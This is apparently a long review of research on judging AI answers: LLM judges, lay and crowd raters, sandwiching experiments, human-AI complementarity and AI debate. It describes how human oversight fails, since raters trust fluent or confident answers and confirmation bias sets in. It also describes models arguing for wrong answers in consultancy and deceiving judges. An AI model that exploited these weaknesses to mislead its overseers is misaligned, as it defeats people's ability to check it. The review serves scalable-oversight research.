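Chemists have less room than lawyers to disagree about what counts as correct, because a reaction either gives the stated product or doesn't. In *ChemCrow* (2023), Bran, Cox and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools and compared it with GPT-4 alone. Expert chemists preferred the answers from the version with tools, mainly because the chemistry was more often right. As a judge, GPT-4 could not distinguish clearly wrong answers by plain GPT-4 from the better ones. The judge was the same model that wrote those wrong answers, so it probably lacked the same knowledge. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result doesn't show how much chemistry current judges know.

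A reference answer should help more in chemistry than in law, because there is less disagreement about the right answer. *MSQA* (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides reference answers for 1,757 graduate-level questions in materials science, such as how a polymer's structure affects its properties. GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference and calls it correct, mostly correct or incorrect.

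GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answers based on the methods or results sections of published papers, and GPT-4o merged them. Two doctoral students in materials science checked a sample of 50. The paper reports that 92.86% were correct, relevant and coherent, which can't be an exact share of 50 but suggests that about one in fourteen had a fault. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it is poorly placed to notice faults in answers it worded itself.

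The scoring is generous too, because answers that are "mostly correct" count as correct. In one reference answer, clusters of a fluorescent compound glow more strongly and their light shifts towards blue when freezing water squeezes them into smaller spaces. If an answer had the light shifting towards red but got everything else right, a judge could reasonably call it mostly correct, and the benchmark would record it as right even though the direction of the shift was backwards.

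Cheung and colleagues also turned the material into 1,757 yes-or-no questions, which a program can mark by looking for the right word. This avoids using an LLM judge that accepts nearly right answers. But it also removes most of the explanation, so the score no longer shows whether a model reached the right answer for the right reason.

### Two kinds of expert standard

Law and chemistry differ in degree. Lawyers agree that citing a non-existent article is an error, and chemists can disagree about which of two workable syntheses is better. But in the legal studies, much of the disagreement between judge and expert falls within the range of disagreement among the experts themselves. The Thai examiners all saw that a provision was missing, yet their marks for the answer ranged from 1 to 8. More legal knowledge would not have helped the judge choose among those marks, because someone first has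 to decide which reading of the rules it should follow.

A claim about the colour of emitted light needs no such decision. A judge that accepts the wrong colour has made a false acceptance, no matter how many other judges agree with it. Strong agreement among LLM judges can therefore hide a real dispute in law, as it did in Thailand, while in chemistry it may mean that the models share a false belief that a database or a laboratory could correct.

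## Human raters without expertise

In the Polish exam, the models' judgments were so well written that the examiners found the flaws only on closer reading. Most people who ask an AI system about their health or tenancy don't know enough to find such flaws at all, and neither do most of the paid raters whose verdicts developers use to compare and train models. Researchers have tested how well such people rate an answer without questioning the model or getting other help.

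### Medical answers of known accuracy

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine website and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high-accuracy if nobody said no and at most two said maybe, and as low-accuracy if most of the physicians had doubts.

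The researchers then showed 96 people ten questions each. Every question came with an answer from either a doctor or GPT-3, without saying which. Participants said whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on other qualities.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
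| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'. Any small leads the low-accuracy answers had could be due to chance, except in the ratings of understanding.

Preferring GPT-3's answers to the doctors' was not clearly a mistake, though. Six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower, and the high- and low-accuracy labels came from physicians who knew it. The low-accuracy label may therefore be too harsh, and an answer could receive it for three "maybe" ratings even if no one called it wrong.

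Comparing the two groups of AI answers avoids the question of whether the doctors were any better. Participants accepted 95% of the good answers and 87% of the doubtful ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54, barely better than guessing. If raters like these scored two chatbots whose accuracy differed by ten percentage points, the scores would differ by less than one point.

Lay people notice some errors. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Each problem had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. If undecided replies count as rejections, the participants' balanced accuracy was 0.76.

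The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. One of Denecke and Gabarron's inaccurate answers told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, and only 11% of participants accepted it. Another attributed a headache and disturbed vision to probable eye strain or dehydration, which sounds more reasonable, and 36% accepted it. With only five inaccurate answers, the average depends heavily on how blatant the errors were. The researchers also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check.

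Seven of the 15 answers carried a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the chatbot can't replace a doctor. Depending on the answer, about 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and about 41% to 88% when there wasn't. The advice and the wording of the disclaimers also varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclaimers, but it gives no reason to rely on them.

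### Legal advice with and without its source

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested whether people would act on legal advice from an LLM. They prepared 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. GPT-4o and a lawyer in the relevant field each wrote short advice on every question. Participants read nine pieces of advice from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

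| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source given (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice, although the difference was about half as large in the second experiment. When they knew the source, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

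In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each text was to come from a lawyer. Their AUC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, so people who want to be more cautious with AI advice can't reliably tell which advice that is. In Shekar and colleagues' study, another group of participants guessed the source of the medical answers correctly 50% to 53% of the time, and was about as confident when wrong as when right.

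Favouring GPT-4o's advice was an error only if the advice was worse, and Schneiders and colleagues did not assess its accuracy. In one worrying example, a council had told someone that they could not put up a coloured metal fence. GPT-4o advised complying, but the lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build, and nothing in the advice would alert them to this.

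### Crowd workers and experts

Paid crowd workers, who do short online tasks, provide many of the human ratings that developers use. In an early comparison, they appeared to do much worse than better-qualified raters. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared 377 crowd workers with 20 people the researchers called experts, each with at least a master's degree. The raters chose the better of two answers to each of 40 general questions. GPT-4 had written the answers, some with deliberate mistakes. The researchers converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means an expected 64% share of wins.

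When judging accuracy alone, crowd workers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955. With those ratings, a correct answer would beat one with errors about 51% of the time. Experts gave ratings of 1,040 and 787, so the correct answer would win about 81% of the time.

This is weaker evidence about an expertise gap than it seems. The researchers chose questions that anyone could answer, and the experts did not specialise in the subjects. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. People can recognise that as bad advice without medical training, so many of the crowd workers were probably not reading carefully.

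Carelessness can't explain every gap between crowd workers and experts. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary on four qualities. The two panels' average ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Yet each crowd worker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four workers, which would not happen if they had rated carelessly or at random.

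The crowd workers' ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system, so a developer who used them to choose between the 16 systems would have learned almost nothing. The usual check, whether raters agree with one another, would not have revealed the problem, because the workers evidently did agree on something other than which system wrote better summaries. Narayanan could not identify the cause. The experts had also rated in two rounds and seen one another's first scores, so the panels differed in procedure as well as in knowledge.

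An LLM judge's scores can agree with experts' scores more closely than crowd workers' scores do. On the same summaries, Qwen2.5-32B's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar pattern on three of four summary qualities. On the fourth, fluency, neither the LLM judges nor the crowd workers agreed with the experts.

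*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowd workers and language models as raters of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter had acknowledged the other person's feelings. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the middle rating of the three experts, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and that middle rating. The middle of three ratings is steadier than one expert's, so the comparison favours Gemini over the experts, but not over the crowd workers, who were measured against the same middle rating.

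Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They also missed faults. One thought the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" validated the person's emotions, but the experts found it dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone goes through. Training may not fix this quickly. Crowd workers who had an hour of training and then rated one set of conversations still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

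For empathy, however, the ratings of the people who received the support are another possible standard. On six questions, such as whether the reply would make someone feel understood, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that this is because crowd workers and recipients both rated too generously. But if a reply is meant to make someone feel understood, that person's opinion matters, and an expert who disagrees with it can be wrong.

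### When the less expert rater is stricter

Raters with less expertise are sometimes stricter than experts. De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *When AI speaks like a specialist*, had ChatGPT-4 and two specialists in inflammatory bowel disease answer 25 common questions from patients. Twelve gastroenterologists then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The six who specialised in the disease gave an average of 4.32, and the six who did not gave 3.95. On accuracy alone, the averages were 4.44 and 3.96.

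A specialist who recognises an answer as correct can give it full marks, while a colleague who is less sure may mark it lower. If the answers were good, the non-specialists wrongly marked them down a little. We can't confirm this from the study because none of the answers had known errors. The groups were also small, and two non-specialists who each marked about a point lower than their colleagues would account for the whole gap. All 12 raters were gastroenterologists, so we can't infer from the result how a patient would rate the same answers.

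Raters in the same profession sometimes reach the same verdict despite differences in experience. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, to compare replies from GPT-3.5 and from physicians to 70 real queries about medicines, without telling them which was which. All three preferred the physicians' replies and found factual errors more often in GPT-3.5's. The newest and the most experienced doctor also rated the physicians' language higher, while the one with four years saw no significant difference. One doctor at each level is too few to show how experience affects ratings, but even the doctor with one year of experience could evidently tell which source was better.

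Lay people and professionals can differ more sharply. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) had 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals from a public advice service compare GPT-4's answers to young people's questions with the service's own answers. The young people rated GPT-4's answers as more relevant and useful. The professionals had no strong preference and often found GPT-4's answers too detailed or lacking in empathy. Skjuve and colleagues also cite a study of questions about sleep, in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers more helpful than specialists' answers and professionals found the opposite.

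### What raters go by instead

People seem to know that they are poor judges of accuracy. Participants who rated health chatbots for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) said that accuracy was hard to assess and that they felt more confident judging clarity, relevance and conciseness. They still penalised missing information and subtle errors that LLM judges tended to overlook. But raters who can't check a claim have to judge it by something else, probably by features that anyone can see.

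Wu and Aji provide the best evidence on length and correct language because they changed these features deliberately. The table shows how many Elo points a correct answer of about 100 words lost with each change when raters judged overall quality.

| Change to the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
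| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 |
| Spelling errors | 50 | 24 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 |

Crowd workers lowered their ratings nearly twice as much when a correct answer was cut to half its length as when it was filled with major errors. Bad grammar also lowered their ratings slightly more than major errors did. Experts penalised short answers just as much as crowd workers did, but penalised major errors far more heavily. The expert figures are less precise because the experts made only 200 comparisons.

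Raters don't always prefer longer answers, though. Schneiders and colleagues' participants preferred GPT-4o's advice even though it averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. The crowd ratings that Narayanan analysed had almost no correlation with length, and the answers in Shekar and colleagues' study did not differ significantly in length. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers. They may value the information rather than the length, which is reasonable if the information is right.

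Fluency may also have raised GPT-3's ratings relative to the doctors'. Participants found its answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate. A standard readability formula showed no significant difference, but such formulas are based on syllable counts and sentence lengths and don't detect typos. One of the doctors' answers had several, including "circulaiton". Shekar and colleagues did not test whether correcting the typos would have changed the ratings, so this explanation is a guess.

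The evidence that complexity sways raters is weaker still. GPT-4o's legal advice scored 72 on a scale of reading difficulty, compared with 57 for the lawyers' advice, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken difficult language for quality. They did not test this, and in Shekar and colleagues' study people preferred the answers they found easier to understand. References may have a similar appeal. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, but this was an observation rather than an experiment.

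There is stronger evidence that a confident tone influences raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment with generated answers that varied in assertiveness. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. A confident tone can therefore affect whether a rater notices a mistake.

Denecke and Gabarron found little effect of tone, but their study was unlikely to detect one because participants barely noticed the intended difference. Asked how confident the answers sounded, they rated accurate ones about 5.4 out of 7 on average when the wording was meant to be confident and 5.3 when it was meant to be tentative. Inaccurate answers averaged about 4 with either wording. Participants seem to have rated answers as confident when they believed them, whatever the wording. They were also more willing to follow the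 two tentative inaccurate answers (3.7 out of 7) than the three confident ones (2.6). The content may explain this better than the tone, since the confident answers included advice to ignore heartburn, but tentative wording does not stop people from accepting bad advice.

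## Sandwiching experiments

The lay raters in the previous section judged a finished answer using only what they already knew. Overseers can often do more, such as questioning the system or looking things up. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use such help to supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts then score the result.

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability at the task, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) explains the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model is trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed posts. People without clinical training, who are not allowed to consult clinicians or medical texts, try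 to get it to give only appropriate advice. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and with reasonable-sounding evidence. When they are satisfied, clinicians review the advice and compare it with what the model produces under clinicians' supervision.

The experts take no part until the end because the non-experts stand in for people supervising a future model that no expert can check. Researchers can repeat the cycle and learn from each failure, but they want a method that would work the first time, with nobody to check the results.

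### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried the design with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. They simplified it by letting participants talk to the assistant but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts.

One task was MMLU, where many questions need knowledge that most people lack. The other was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they needed the assistant to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

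| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The combined vote gives more weight to people who were more confident. On both tasks, individuals with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant's best result. People with the assistant also outscored people without it, by between 12 points (the combined vote on MMLU) and 36 points (the combined vote on QuALITY).

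The results leave out one person from each task who did very well without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded them because people who outperform the model don't count as non-experts in this design. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% and 57%, so the gains over unaided people would probably have been smaller. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer never does. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

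A more serious problem is that the participants couldn't tell which of their answers to trust. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

### Knowing different things

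A human-AI team can outperform both of its members without anyone detecting an error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that this had happened on MMLU. In their reanalysis of the conversations, participants had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for questions they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite pattern if the gain had come from cross-examining the assistant. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some participants instead answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

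The reanalysis doesn't prove this, because people probably ask more about harder questions, and they would get more of those wrong however well they questioned the assistant. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25), which is what people scored on MMLU without help. If this person copies the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and the assistant is right 57% of the time on those questions too, the score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or 75%.

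The participants scored 75.4%, though the close match with the calculation is partly luck. People are sometimes wrong when they feel sure, and a question that a person can answer is probably easier for the assistant too, so the strategy is less effective than the calculation assumes. But participants may have got better answers out of the assistant than the researchers did by asking it directly.

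The person in this example overrules the assistant only on questions they could have answered alone, and accepts every mistake on the rest. The team's accuracy is 18 points higher than the assistant's, even though the person has no skill at judging answers they don't already know.

The gain from this strategy depends on three numbers. Let s be the share of questions the person feels sure about, h the person's accuracy on those questions, and m the model's accuracy on the same questions. On the remaining questions the team copies the model, so they add nothing to the difference between the team and the model. The gain is therefore

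gain = s(h − m)

The table shows the gain in percentage points for a person who feels sure about 43% of questions, if the model is equally accurate on all the questions.

| Model's accuracy | Person always right when sure | Person right 95% of the time when sure |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | +18 | +16 |
| 75% | +11 | +9 |
| 90% | +4 | +2 |
| 99% | +0.4 | −1.7 |

As the model learns more, it makes fewer mistakes that the person could correct from memory. Eventually a person who is occasionally wrong does more harm than good by overruling it. A sandwiching result that depends on people and models knowing different things is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would work with a better model.

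The gain on QuALITY is more encouraging. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and whether the answer was right. Participants reported asking the assistant for a quotation and searching the story for it, or looking up a name the assistant had mentioned. These checks worked because participants, who lacked time rather than knowledge, had the story in front of them and could understand it.

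### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects that few participants would already know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They could not look anything up. The researchers told them that GPT-3.5 was usually but not always right, and passed on the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful.

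When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so a participant who deferred to those answers would have scored 75%. The participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. The conversation helped them a great deal, but they still did worse than the model, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The participants were less accurate than the model, but by balanced accuracy they were better overseers than someone who always defers to it. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) rejected its answer and ended up with the right one. Their overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for always deferring.

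Even the 72 successful conversations overstate the participants' skill. Recchia and colleagues read them and found that in 20, GPT-3.5 had argued for the correct answer this time. In another 12, the participant had entered the wrong choice by accident, already knew the answer, used an outside source or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 conversations, about a fifth of the wrong answers, in which people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Looking for contradictions works on a model that makes things up as it goes along, but it would probably fail against one that had a consistent false belief or was good at deceiving people.

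Half of the participants first read two arguments written by an AI model, one for each answer, as in a single round of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But reading both arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they were clearly more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, average accuracy is a poor measure of the benefit, which could appear only on the quarter of questions the model got wrong.

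Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if a model that imitated their questioning strategy became much more accurate, but this made no measurable difference to their performance.

### Confirmation bias

People in the first study spent about seven minutes on a question and had no independent source to check against. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Participants first gave a probability for each of the two answers, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. They could not use other AI systems.

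This is open consultancy, in which the model picks the answer itself and argues for it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually right. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about translating a sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included looking up the two Lojban verbs that distinguished the options.

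| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only (ten people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer, then web search | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web search | 73% | 6 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | |

After twenty minutes of research per question, people did no better than the model they were checking. The research questions didn't help either. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those who received them did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Domain experts thought that only about 40% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have had more effect.

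Across both waves, people who received the research questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong. The questions seem to have made them more doubtful in general without helping them see which answers to doubt. Similarly, better prompts led the LLM judges that looked for omissions in medical answers to flag more omissions, whether real or not.

The most worrying result is that people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so searching was of some use, but on average it still misled people on the questions where they most needed help.

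Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Such information is easy to find when an answer is long. If GPT-4 gives five reasons and four are true, a person who looks up any of those four will find support for it and may come to trust the conclusion, even though the conclusion depends on the fifth reason, which is false.

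Another possible explanation is that the most accessible web pages are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people would have tended towards the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. One could separate the two explanations by comparing how people with and without GPT-4's answer did on just those questions.

The scores of the ten people who worked without any AI give some support to the idea that seeing the answer first is harmful. Their average matched the other groups', but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. If the AI made no difference, the chance that the top two of the 116 people would both come from this group is less than 1%. Perhaps good researchers lose their advantage when they start from an answer that is usually right, while weak ones gain from it.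 But the researchers recruited this group separately rather than at random, so its members may have differed from the others in ability or effort, and ten people is a very small sample.

If seeing the answer is the problem, one remedy is to show the overseer evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested an AI assistant that helped people check facts in AI output. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own label, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

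Hiding the verdict isn't always possible, because overseers can often guess it. An overseer checking whether a powerful model is safe already knows that the model will say it is safe, and may expect such a capable system to be right. Recchia and colleagues argue that this expectation could bias the overseer before any oversight method begins, and that researchers should test their methods on people who have this expectation.

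They also tried to use the best research to improve AI judgments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top scorers had researched a question, had it write similar records for new questions, and then included those records when asking it for answers. It did no better than when they asked it directly, perhaps because it had written the records without doing any actual searches.

Both studies used models from 2023, and every question had two options. This made the task easier than real oversight, because anyone who finds a flaw in one answer has a good reason to choose the other. An overseer who rejects a page of legal advice still doesn't know what the right advice is. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, so a person can score higher by deferring to them. They might write better research questions too, so the failure of GPT-4's list doesn't rule out the idea.

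### The same problem with newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested lay people alongside a much stronger model, GPT-5-mini. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions from nine existing tests, which covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. The researchers dropped one test on which the model was almost perfect. On the other eight, the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time.

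The researchers then combined the two by using the people's answer when the model was unsure. The best version scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone, but the study was far too small to show that such a slight gain was real.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a referee who always knew which of the two to believe could have reached only about 78% accuracy. If their mistakes had been independent, that share would have been about 16% (0.50 × 0.31) rather than 8.9%, which means questions that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for people. This is the shrinking gain from the earlier table, measured on real people and a fairly recent model.

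The researchers also could not find the 8.9%. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a follow-up from October, a gain depends on people and AI making different errors and on a way to exploit the difference. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, which undermines the obvious method of calling on people when the model reports low confidence. On the deception tests, its confidence gave no information about whether it was correct, yet these were among the tests where people could help most. On one of them, people noticed social manipulation while the model noticed technical threats.

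Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. On these questions, people working alone scored 28.4% and the model scored 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they scored 38.3%. Most of that improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. People tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

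In some subjects, the model already outperforms the experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology training access to several leading models of 2025. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, these novices beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may not be fair to them. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study. In subjects like these, expert judgment is a poor standard for a sandwiching experiment, and researchers need answer keys that don't depend on it.

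### Many small choices

A non-expert knows some things that no model can learn by reading more, such as what they want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their non-expert wants a website but can't write or check a professional specification. An AI system splits the job into a tree of smaller topics and asks about each in turn. The questions are easy to answer because the user only has to choose or rank options, and can say that they don't know or don't care. After each topic, the system records the user's preferences and revises the remaining questions. At the end, it writes the full specification.

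For each of 37 cases, the researchers prepared a target specification from a real website. They scored the new specification by the share of the target's requirements that it met.

| Model writing the specification | No interaction | Free-form chat | Many small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

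Small choices gave the best result with all three models, but the gain varied a lot. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 54% relative gain over free-form chat with Gemini. That is a weak baseline, because chat made Gemini's specifications worse than no interaction did. Compared with no interaction, small choices added 9 points with Gemini and only 2 with Claude.

The study used models in most of the roles that people would fill in a sandwiching experiment. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and answered questions using the target specification. Another model did most of the scoring, using requirements that a model had written. Human annotators found almost none of those requirements unreasonable, and three LLM judges mostly agreed with one another, but agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. The researchers also hired one human non-expert for 10 cases, and the scores rose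 as that person answered more questions.

They also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, rewarding it when the simulated user gave fewer "don't care" replies. This raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the target specification raised it to 0.559, but those rewards break Cotra's rule against using expert knowledge before the end.

Breaking a task into small questions can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split up their deception tests and pass the uncertain parts to people. For a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about the advice but none about whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. The method did not improve results on any of the three deception tests.

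Users can still defer to a system that asks them to make small choices, as the real user in Zhou and colleagues' study did. For a tool that monitors website speed, the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be, what should count as slow, and which regions to cover. The user chose the regions and accepted the system's recommendations on the other two.

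## Debate and other help from the models being judged

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study read one model's case for its own answer and had to find the false reason among the true ones without help. In a debate, a second model helps with this search because it argues for the opposing answer, and exposing the first model's mistakes strengthens its case. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

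### How a session runs

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Each debater, who was assigned an answer at random, then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then commented or asked questions, and the debaters replied in turn. Each reply could include short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge updated the probabilities and either ended the debate or continued it.

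A judge who stopped after continuing t times, with probability p on the right answer, scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who says 50% at the start scores −1. A judge who assigns a probability of 90% to the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who assigns it 10% scores about −3.3, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

Consultancy followed the same steps with one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. That makes it comparable with debate but unlike ordinary use, where a model argues for its own answer. It also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. A judge who always agrees with a consultant whose answer is randomly assigned is right 50% of the time, but would be right 84% of the time if the consultant chose its own answer and was right that often.

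### Judges who lacked only the text

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates on questions from the same collection, but judges did not become clearly more accurate. The table shows judges' accuracy in two later studies, the one by Michael and colleagues and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of story questions.

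| Judges and experts | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: people judging human experts | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael: people judging GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan: people judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan: LLMs judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. The judges' average score in human consultancy was −1.24, worse than if they had immediately answered 50% and stopped. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which helps explain why consultancy with GPT-4 did as well as debate.

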